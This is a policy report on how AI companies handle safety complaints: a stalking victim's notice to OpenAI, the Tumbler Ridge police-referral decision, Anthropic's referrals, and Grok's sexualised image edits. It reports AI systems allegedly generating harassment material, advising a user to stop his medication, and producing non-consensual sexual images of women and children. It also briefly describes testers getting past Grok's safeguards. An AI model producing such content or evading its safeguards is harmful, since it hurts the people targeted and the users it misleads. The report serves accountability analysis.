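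Judging the danger is harder because the man's chats and Doe's notice each give only one person's side. His chats could prove that he was producing reports about her, but they could not show whether he would come to her house. Doe knew things OpenAI could not see, such as whether he had threatened her in person or owned a weapon. OpenAI's reply invited her to send more documents but asked her no questions. A trained employee could have learned more from a ten-minute call with her than from another week of reviewing his account.

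A ban also carries risks. When the man lost his account for a day, he sent frantic emails and demanded a phone call, and he might have blamed Doe for a second ban. He could also have switched to another chatbot. But ChatGPT was allegedly producing the material he used to harass her, so leaving his account active allowed the harm to continue. OpenAI probably should have warned Doe and the police officer, so that they could prepare for his reaction, and then quickly suspended him.

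Doe asked OpenAI to preserve seven months of the man's data, and the reply did not mention this request. A company can easily lock a copy of an account without anybody reading it, and it should do so on the day such a notice arrives, because the user may delete his chats or the company's deletion schedule may remove them. The copy should include the internal record of the ban and its reversal.

### What OpenAI could tell her

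OpenAI told Doe that, for privacy reasons, it could not discuss action against a user. Privacy is a sound reason for not sending her the user's chats. US law on stored communications allows a provider to give messages to the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but it has no matching exception for giving them to private citizens. It is unsettled whether that law covers chatbot conversations, which gives a company another reason for caution.

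A warning can be much shorter than a transcript. Since the 1970s, California has required psychotherapists to protect people a patient seriously threatens, for example by warning them. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in November 2026, in lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, that it should not have to meet the standard for therapists. The comparison is imperfect, because a therapist knows her patients and a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users. It fits better once the possible victim has told the company who she and the user are, because the company no longer has to find either of them.

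Doe had already told the police about the harassment, but they may not have known what OpenAI had found in August. OpenAI could have considered referring the case to them under its criteria for contacting the police, which it revised in 2026 after the shooting. No incident reporting law required it to tell an authority.

Her lawyers describe the reply as a promise to take "appropriate action". The email actually said that OpenAI takes such action where it identifies violations, so Doe could not tell whether it had found any. A more useful reply would have told her:

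- whether someone on the trust and safety team had read her notice, and when she would hear from that person again
- whether OpenAI had preserved the data, and how the police could request it
- whom to contact, day or night, if he threatened her.

None of this reveals anything about the man. Confirming a suspension is a closer question, but once OpenAI had verified who she was, it should probably have told her whether it had suspended his account, because the answer affects how she protects herself and discloses little about him. The lawsuit mentions no further message from Doe to OpenAI after the threats became explicit at the end of December. By then she had heard nothing for more than six weeks and had little reason to expect an answer.

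### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Other people have also struggled to get a response from OpenAI. WIRED's *People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help* (2025) is based on 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025, that the magazine obtained from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. Seven, all dated March 2025 or later, alleged that ChatGPT had caused severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises.

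One complaint came from a mother in Utah, who reported that ChatGPT was telling her son to stop taking his prescribed medication and warning him that his parents were dangerous. Like Doe, she was complaining about conversations she was not part of. Several complainants wrote that they went to the FTC because they could not reach anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI told WIRED that trained staff read the emails to its support team and escalate sensitive ones. Doe's notice arrived three weeks after WIRED published its article.

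Nobody verified the seven complaints, and they cannot show how common such harm is. They make up 3.5% of the 200, but that share depends on who writes to the FTC. Few people in a crisis would think of filing a consumer complaint, and more may do so after reading about similar cases, so the 2025 cluster could reflect publicity as well as a change in ChatGPT. By comparison, OpenAI estimates that roughly 500,000 users a week show signs of possible psychosis or mania, though many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT.

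The complaints are more useful as leads. A report that a chatbot advised someone to stop a medicine is specific enough for OpenAI to check, because it has the conversation and the FTC does not. A person with delusions may be wrong about what the chatbot intended but still quote it correctly. The complaints are also fairly good evidence that OpenAI was hard to reach, because the complainants experienced that themselves. Paul Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective, alleges in a May 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, according to Tech Observer. The allegation has not been proven.

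### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses dangerous conversations but doesn't require companies to report individual cases. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT arguably fits the definition, since many people use it for companionship.

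An operator may not offer such a chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish its details. From 1 July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. The report may not contain personal information about users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

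Asking for totals makes sense because people might stop confiding in a chatbot if each mention of suicide were reported to the state, and an authority could do little with hundreds of thousands of such reports. A company can also count referrals without deciding whether its chatbot caused harm, the decision that makes reporting under the EU's AI Act so difficult.

The number of referrals mostly measures how often a company's detector flags users. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year. One detects 90% of them and reports 9,000 referrals, while the other detects 30% and reports 3,000. The second company looks safer because it misses more people. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which should narrow such gaps, but it does not require them to report how many users they have or how many cases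 they miss. The figures also arrive late, since a referral in January 2026 need not reach the state until July 2027, and they would not include a death that followed it.

SB 243 would not have helped Doe either. Its protocol is meant to keep users from harming themselves, but the user in this case threatened Doe. Counting referrals would not have shown that her notice went unanswered.

Annual totals are reasonable for tracking routine crisis messages, and the state could make them far more informative by adding the number of users, detector test results, the number of third-party complaints, and the median time until a specialist read those complaints. Deaths and credible threats against an identified person are rare enough to be reported individually and confidentially. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to decide by a deadline whether Doe's notice required such a report, and someone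 would have had to read the man's file to decide.

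## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's banned account and the decision not to call police

In June 2025, OpenAI's own monitoring, rather than a complaint, led it to the account of a teenager who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Employees read her chats, and the company banned her but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people. OpenAI says it would report the same account today, so the dispute is mostly about what the threshold for calling the police should be and who should set it.

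### From the flag to the shooting

After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI classed the chats as "furtherance of violent activities". About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story.

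OpenAI's reviewers and leaders apparently disagreed about whether to call police. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that the leaders declined because the case fell short of a "higher threshold", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI confirms that it considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the claim that its leaders overruled the reviewers remains an allegation.

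Outsiders cannot yet judge who was right, because OpenAI has not published the chats. It refused to show them to the province, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that the user had discussed attacking a famous, real shopping mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If so, the reviewers had a named target, although not the one she later attacked.

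After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. O'Leary does not explain in the letter why the system missed it. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI had a name, an email address and an approximate location for both accounts. If so, an employee might have found the second account by searching for her manually a few weeks after the ban.

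A ban stops someone from misusing the product through one account, but it does not make them less dangerous. If the company does not also tell the police, it can no longer see what the person is doing, and nobody else knows to watch them. When a company bans someone for apparently planning violence, it should schedule searches for new accounts by that person, perhaps after a week, a month and three months. If a search finds one, that is new evidence and a reason to reconsider calling the police.

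On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports 27 wounded. After learning of the shooting, OpenAI employees contacted the RCMP with information about her use of ChatGPT. In April Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

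### What counts as credible and imminent

In 2025 OpenAI referred a user to the police only if the case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. A school shooting obviously involves such harm, but it is harder for a reviewer to judge whether the user means it ("credible") and how soon the user might act ("imminent").

If imminent means within hours or days, the reviewers who saw no imminent danger in June were right, since the attack was eight months away. In that case the test was at fault, and more careful reviewers would have reached the same result. Imminence is a sensible condition for an emergency call, when officers have to leave at once and cannot check anything first. It is a poor condition for telling the police at all, because a warning months ahead gives officers time to find out whether someone has access to a gun, talk to the family and perhaps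 get the person treatment.

There are reasons to keep the word "imminent". Many people who write about violence never act, and waiting for signs of urgency spares most of them a visit from the police. It also keeps a company's disclosures close to the emergencies in which US law most clearly lets it hand over private messages. But a company could report credible and imminent threats to the emergency line immediately, and send credible threats with no sign of timing within a few days to a police unit that specialises in assessing threats.

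OpenAI's test was about risk, but its explanation of the decision also used a narrower standard. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A user can be dangerous without describing a plan, and a detailed plan may be written for a novel. A reviewer who waits for a target, a weapon and a date will miss a dangerous user who doesn't mention the date.

Chats can show what a user asked, how often she returned to the subject, whether her questions became more practical and whether she named a real place. They usually can't show whether she owns a gun or is writing fiction, or what the people around her have noticed. The Independent reports that the shooter had a history of contacts with the police over her mental health. OpenAI presumably did not know that, and the police did not know about the chats. Either fact alone may have seemed too little to act on, much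 as Jane Doe's notice about her stalker looked less urgent without OpenAI's record of his earlier ban.

A reviewer therefore cannot predict whether a user will attack anyone, but she can check whether the chats contain something that the police could verify and she could not, such as a named place or a claim to have bought a rifle. If Mother Jones is right about the mall, this check would probably have led to a call to the police in June 2025.

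### OpenAI's revised criteria

O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 describes looser criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, repeats them and adds detail about the review.

| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for calling the police | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Evidence | OpenAI looked for credible and imminent planning | The user need not have discussed the target, means and timing |
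| Difficult cases | Employees discussed the case; leaders allegedly decided it | Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess the risk |
| Contact with Canadian police | OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting | Direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre |
| The shooter's account | Ban without referral | OpenAI says it would refer the account |

OpenAI's test still requires a risk to be both imminent and credible, though a user now has to reveal less before OpenAI will infer such a risk. This is a sensible correction, but it leaves more to judgement. Two experts could read the same chats under criteria that OpenAI calls "flexible" and reach opposite conclusions.

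OpenAI uses classifiers and other automated tools to flag conversations and accounts. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismisses the flag, bans the user or passes the case on. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, where investigators rate the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral to the police.

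It is unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with experts "several months ago". Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. If the new criteria were in place before 10 February, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported the June account, but did not go back and apply it. A company that lowers its threshold should immediately reopen the cases that fell just short of the old one.

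Solomon asked for something like this in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that he told Altman to have OpenAI reassess, for referral to the RCMP, every message it had flagged in the past year. By September, according to Solomon's office, OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases, but it was too early to call its measures sufficient. *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (meadowlakeNOW, 2026) reported that Canada's AI safety institute got access to OpenAI's protocols in April. The institute was still examining the company's practices in September.

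OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account to police is hard to test, because everyone involved knows that the user went on to commit the shooting. The institute could test it by changing the identifying details in the June chats, mixing them with similar files and asking reviewers who don't know the case to apply the new criteria. If only half of the reviewers would call the police, the new criteria are much weaker than the letter suggests.

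### Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn

None of the laws on incident reporting required OpenAI to call the police. They cover harm that an AI system causes or data that a company exposes, not a user's own plans. The plaintiffs suing over the shooting argue instead that OpenAI had a duty under California's common law, which judges develop case by case.

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. Families filed seven in April. People who were at the school filed 30 more on 2 September, accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province wants to recover public costs, including policing, health care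 and a new school, and it wants changes to ChatGPT.

Its first claim builds on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student told his psychologist he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The ruling created a duty for therapists to protect people from dangerous patients, including when a therapist should have recognised the danger but did not.

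No court has applied that duty to an AI company, and doing so would extend it considerably. California law now limits the therapist's duty to cases with a reasonably identifiable victim. The shooter reportedly named a mall, not a person, so British Columbia has to persuade the court that OpenAI owed a duty to the public at large and could meet it by telling the police. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts and rejects the comparison with therapists. The province can reasonably reply that OpenAI chose to have people read such chats and decide whether they were dangerous.

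A related claim, negligent undertaking, relies on that choice. The province argues that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. According to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, OpenAI announced later in 2025 that reviewers look at chats from users who intend to harm others and may involve the police. The claim may be weaker because this announcement came after the June ban. It could also discourage monitoring, since companies liable only for dangers their reviewers saw could protect themselves by reviewing less. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring reasonable monitoring, but companies would then have to search private conversations.

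Causation is the other large obstacle. The complaint asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, particularly as the police already knew her, but nobody knows what officers would have done in June 2025 with a report about a mall. In *Tarasoff*, the woman died even though the police had received a warning.

Canada's Parliament may settle part of the question before the courts do. The government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, and it was still before Parliament in late September. The bill would require AI chatbot companies to reduce harmful outputs and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) describes a duty to interrupt certain crisis conversations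 and direct the user to human help. Such an interruption might have changed what the shooter read, but it would not by itself have alerted the RCMP to her.

The Government of British Columbia (2026) has called for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies, and its attorney general has asked for changes to the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law applies to technology companies as it does to any other company. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press (carried by CityNews) that existing offences together with Bill C-34 would be enough.

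### Referrals by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), which summarises a company post of 30 October. The post did not break the number down by country or outcome. It also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI refers more people than it did before the shooting.

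Even with the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in spring 2025, 200 referrals a quarter would be only one for every 2.5 million users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images, which can be illegal in themselves, but a company has to interpret a violent chat and decide for itself whether to report it.

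OpenAI is also adding measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account of someone who keeps returning to the subject. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house, which a reviewer almost never knows.

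*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) uses press accounts of the police reports to describe two referrals that Anthropic made within about six weeks. In one case, a user told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and informed the San Francisco police the following Tuesday at 9 a.m. He told a reporter that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

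In the second case, a woman in Florida told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she had been using Claude as a diary.

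Both users named a target and claimed to have a weapon, so either case could plausibly have met even OpenAI's old test. It is harder to say whether Anthropic acted fast enough. Almost four days passed between the threat against Amodei and the report to the police, which is a long time if the danger was imminent, though it is unclear when a reviewer first read the messages. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest in the San Francisco case, because it was judging a threat to its own staff. A company in that position should have an outsider review the decision, even if only afterwards. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published the threshold for referral in either case, or explained what happens to conversations that fall below it.

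### Whether companies should call the police sooner

The case for calling sooner is that police can check gun licences and earlier reports, visit the person at home and speak to a school. A company can only close an account, and the shooter got around the ban. A mistaken referral may lead to an awkward conversation with an officer, which is much less serious than the several deaths that may follow a missed one.

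A visit can go worse than an awkward conversation, though. Some of the people visited will be ill or frightened, and some visits will end in an arrest or an injury. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, points to earlier systems that caught innocent people, such as parents who had photographed their child in the bath and travellers who struggled to get off no-fly lists. He told CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that any such system will produce false positives. Threats, like serious complaints in a support queue, are so rare that even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless people.

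Referring more users to the police could also discourage people from seeking help they need. Unwanted thoughts of hurting someone are a well-known symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they usually horrify the people who have them. If a man confides such thoughts to a chatbot, it may suggest seeing a doctor, but he may tell nobody if he expects a police officer to come. The risk is worse in countries where the police treat political anger as a threat, so a company with users almost everywhere cannot have one rule for what it hands over.

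Another objection is that private companies become monitors of speech. In many countries the police need a warrant to read someone's diary, but a company can read what its users write and volunteer it to the police. This is a strong objection to scanning more conversations, but a weaker one in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI had already scanned the chats, shown them to several employees and banned the user. She had already lost most of her privacy, and a referral would have added a disclosure to the police but no further reading by OpenAI. The province argues that OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the US and Europe allowed a referral, because it permitted the company to share data with authorities to protect the public.

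That suggests lowering the threshold only for users whom a company has already banned over violence after a human review. The company could first send police a short summary, the user's identity and the few messages that caused concern, and police could obtain the rest through legal process. The company should record why it did or did not call. If a reviewer recommends a referral and a manager refuses, a second expert should review the case the same day. It is uncertain whether police could handle the referrals, because OpenAI has not published how many users it bans for violence. Bruno warns that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm police.

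### Which data would show whether referrals work

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and what it calls relevant data. A count of referrals alone would not be very informative. Arrests would also be a poor measure, because an overreaction can lead to an arrest as easily as a real plot can.

The most direct measure would be the number of attacks that referrals prevent, but attacks are too rare for this to be practical. Suppose OpenAI refers 800 users a year and 1% of them would otherwise attack someone, which is probably too high. If the police stop half of those attacks, four happen each year instead of eight. Researchers comparing these users with 800 equally dangerous but unreported users would need about six years of data to have a good chance of distinguishing the effect from luck. It would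 also be unethical to leave dangerous users unreported just to create that comparison group.

Police feedback would arrive much sooner. For each referral, officers could tell the company within a month whether they found a weapon, a plan, a person in crisis, a harmless user or the wrong person. Publishing those answers by country, along with the time between the user's message and the call to police, would show how many referrals gave police something to act on. The answers should include what happened to the harmless users, such as whether they spent a night in custody or lost a job.

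Finding missed cases requires a different method. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company bans 5,000 users over violence and refers 200 of them. Independent threat assessors then read a random 300 of the other 4,800 files, with names removed, and say they would have wanted to see six. That 2% rate implies about 96 missed referrals in total, or between roughly 35 and 205 allowing for chance. The company would learn that its threshold was too high before anyone got hurt. Ottawa and OpenAI have reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC. The same experts could review these files.

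After every serious attack, companies should also search for the attacker's accounts and publish whether they had flagged any. OpenAI did this after Tumbler Ridge and found the second account. Companies should publish searches that find nothing too, because they show how many attackers a lower threshold could not have caught.

The effect on people seeking help is the hardest to measure. A company could count how many users mention violent thoughts before and after a widely reported arrest, such as the one in Florida, and how many of them accept a referral to a crisis line. If both numbers fall sharply and stay low, some users have probably stopped asking for help.

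## Complaints about sexual images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, people began complaining that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was turning photographs of women and children into sexual images. The feature that made the images was open to everyone, so banning one dangerous user, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, could not have solved the problem. Grok also published the images through its account on X, the social network that xAI owns. When a user replied to a woman's photo and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, the account posted the result under the photo.

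xAI took about two weeks to block such edits by that account, and testers could still get similar images from its other products afterwards. By early December 2026 the company faced investigations and lawsuits in several countries, but no publicly known fine over the images.

### From the first complaints to the restrictions

xAI had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European research group. In December the company opened image generation and editing to all users, as Virginia's later lawsuit recounts in HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, a reprint of an Associated Press report. AI Forensics dates the first acknowledgement of abuse to 28 December, when the Grok account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16.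 A chatbot's apology is generated text, so it does not show that anyone at xAI had opened an incident. It did give xAI's staff a good reason to open one that day.

Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised image of herself. The same day, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users.

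| Date in January 2026 | What Musk, xAI or X did | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Musk warned that people who make illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who upload it | The whole feature |
| 4th | X promised to act against illegal content | On the 9th, outside analysts found ways around the safeguards within 15 minutes |
| 8th or 9th | X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying users | Paying users could carry on, and so could users of Grok's separate app and website |
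| 14th | X blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and blocked some images in countries where they are illegal | Reporters got bikini images from the free Grok app the same evening |

The analysts worked for the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, which described their search in *Grok’d*. TechYes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* describes the reporters' test of the free app.

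Charging for the feature considerably reduced the number of images, because verified users had previously made only 22% of them, but it did not protect women whose harassers had subscriptions. The 14 January block was more effective on the public account. AI Forensics found that about half of Grok's images in late December showed people in minimal attire, but less than 10% did on 13 and 14 January, so some safeguards were probably working before X announced them. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

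### How many images Grok made

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published for AI Forensics, was the first large analysis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, later produced the most widely quoted estimate, of 3 million sexualized images (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

| Estimate | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, in any clothing |
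| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 sexualised images of children, or more than 23,000 in total |

All three relied on AI models to classify the images. Bouchaud checked 100 by hand, and the Times reviewed a selection. The totals differ partly because the Times counted only women, while the CCDH also counted men and children and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The CCDH did not look at the users' requests, so its estimate of 3 million sexualised images does not measure the number of victims, because it includes invented people and adults who asked for a bikini picture of themselves.

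The figure for children rests on 101 images. Even if every image was classified correctly, sampling error alone would leave a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the true total. Mistakes in judging age and sexual content are probably a larger source of error. When Bouchaud checked the young-looking people by hand, he found 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire. That is less than a third of the CCDH's number from a sample of the same size, though his sample was mostly from before the surge. Even the lowest of these figures implies thousands of images of children.

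### Why removing images one at a time failed

If Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, it averaged 200,000 a day. If a reviewer needed one minute to judge and remove each image, X would have needed more than 400 reviewers working eight-hour days to keep up. Users could also replace any removed image by typing another short request.

Removal was also incomplete. On 15 January, 29% of the child images in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. If the same share held for the estimated total, about 6,800 were still accessible. Even where X had removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view the image. Before a company tells a complainant that an image has been removed, it should check that the file is gone as well as the post.

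A victim also has to find an image before she can complain about it. In Bouchaud's data, 95% of requests to Grok were replies to existing posts, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the post's author. A woman might see the result in her notifications if she had posted the photo herself, but not if a stranger had posted it. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticize EU law for depending on victims to find and report deepfakes. They searched 200 websites and linked 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, though for many they found only a search entry or an advertisement for an undressing tool, not an image.

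### When many complaints are one product incident

Staff who handle content complaints usually check whether an image breaks the rules. When their company's own product made the image, they also need to check whether the product would make another like it. An employee can often find out in minutes by sending the same request with a photo of an adult who has agreed to the test. If the product generates a similar image, the complaint is about a fault in the product, and the response needs to go beyond removing the original image.

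A company could open a product incident when two unrelated people complain about the same feature and an ordinary request reproduces the result. For a sexualised image of a child, one confirmed case should be enough, and nobody should try to reproduce it, since making such an image is a crime. This rule does not require a rise in complaint volume, which was the main signal when Claude's answers got worse in 2025. xAI would have opened an incident under this rule by 28 December, three days before the surge.

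xAI would still need to answer individual complaints while engineers worked on the feature. Each record should include the image, the request, the type of account and the product used. xAI would have known almost immediately from the wording of the requests whether users were bypassing Grok's safeguards or simply asking for the images.

xAI could have disabled the editing of photos of people in the model or in the software around it, which would have covered every product. X could have stopped the Grok account from posting images, which would have ended the public display but left the app working. Because xAI owned X, neither had to wait for another company. Apple and Google could have removed the Grok app from their stores, and their policies prohibit apps that make such images, but Engadget reported on 22 January that neither had done so.

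It is less clear who inside xAI had both the authority and a reason to switch the feature off. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The head of the company was promoting the feature, and on 6 January X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. Suspending the feature for a few days would have done little harm, since people who wanted to restore an old family photo could have waited.

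### Testing whether a restriction worked

X's 14 January announcement set different rules for the Grok account and the Grok tab on X, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down*. A tester who tried only the account would have reported that the restrictions worked. A test has to cover each product, free and paid accounts, and countries with and without the block. It should also include requests for close substitutes, such as a leotard instead of a bikini. A separate test, with ordinary photos and no sexual requests, has to check whether the software recognises children.

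Nine reporters asked Grok for sexualized images of people in photos for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), telling the chatbot that those people had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, an automated summary. With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance. The results show that the restriction did not cover the private chatbot, but not how often Grok complied with ordinary users, because the reporters chose their own prompts.

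Even if Grok refused 300 test requests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If users made 100,000 such requests a day (a hypothetical figure), Grok could produce up to 1,000 new images daily. xAI therefore also had to keep sampling what Grok produced for real users, as AI Forensics did from outside the company, and measure both the number of these images and their share of the total.

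### Laws under which a complaint starts the deadline

The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request from the person depicted or someone acting for them. The 48 hours start when the request arrives, even if no one has read it. The request must be signed, identify the image and state that the person depicted did not consent. The Act covers realistic AI-made images as well as photographs, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

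The removal rule took effect four months after the January surge and would have helped only some of the victims. The Act defines an intimate image by nudity, sexual acts or sexual fluids, so an edit that shows someone in an ordinary bikini does not count. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies of a reported image, but a new edit of the same photo needs a new request. The rule probably does not cover Grok's standalone app, because the app is not mainly for sharing users' content.

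Another US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. They must also preserve what they report. They do not have to search for such material, but a company gains actual knowledge when an employee opens a complaint and sees it. The duty covers altered photos of identifiable children and computer-generated images that look real. It applies to sexually explicit material, which can include a lascivious picture of a partly clothed child but not every picture of a child in swimwear. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 images in the CCDH's estimate as child sexual abuse material, but the CCDH's definition is broader than the law's, so a US provider probably had to report fewer.

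Neither duty requires the company to determine why its product made the image or whether anyone was harmed. Under the EU AI Act's incident rules, xAI would first have had to judge whether its model had led to a serious incident, such as an infringement of fundamental rights. A content rule is much easier to apply to a complaint, but a platform could meet every 48-hour deadline without telling any authority that its own chatbot was making the images. The clearing house might notice a sudden rise in reports, but it does not regulate products.

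European platform law partly fills this gap. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, X must remove illegal content swiftly once it knows about it and act appropriately on complaints. It must also assess the risk before making a significant change to its service. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Assessing the risks of photo editing before its release could have prevented more harm than any removal deadline.

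In early December 2026 the EU also banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced its existing ones.

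### xAI's defence and the replies to it

The company has mostly blamed users. AI Forensics notes that the company's terms make users responsible for what Grok produces. In January Musk also blamed occasional "adversarial hacking" of prompts. According to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, X's safety account said in November 2026 that people who made explicit deepfakes had "deliberately" broken the terms. It also said that it would keep adjusting its protections as abusers changed tactics. The company says it acted promptly, suspends accounts and informs the police. It has also sued one user.

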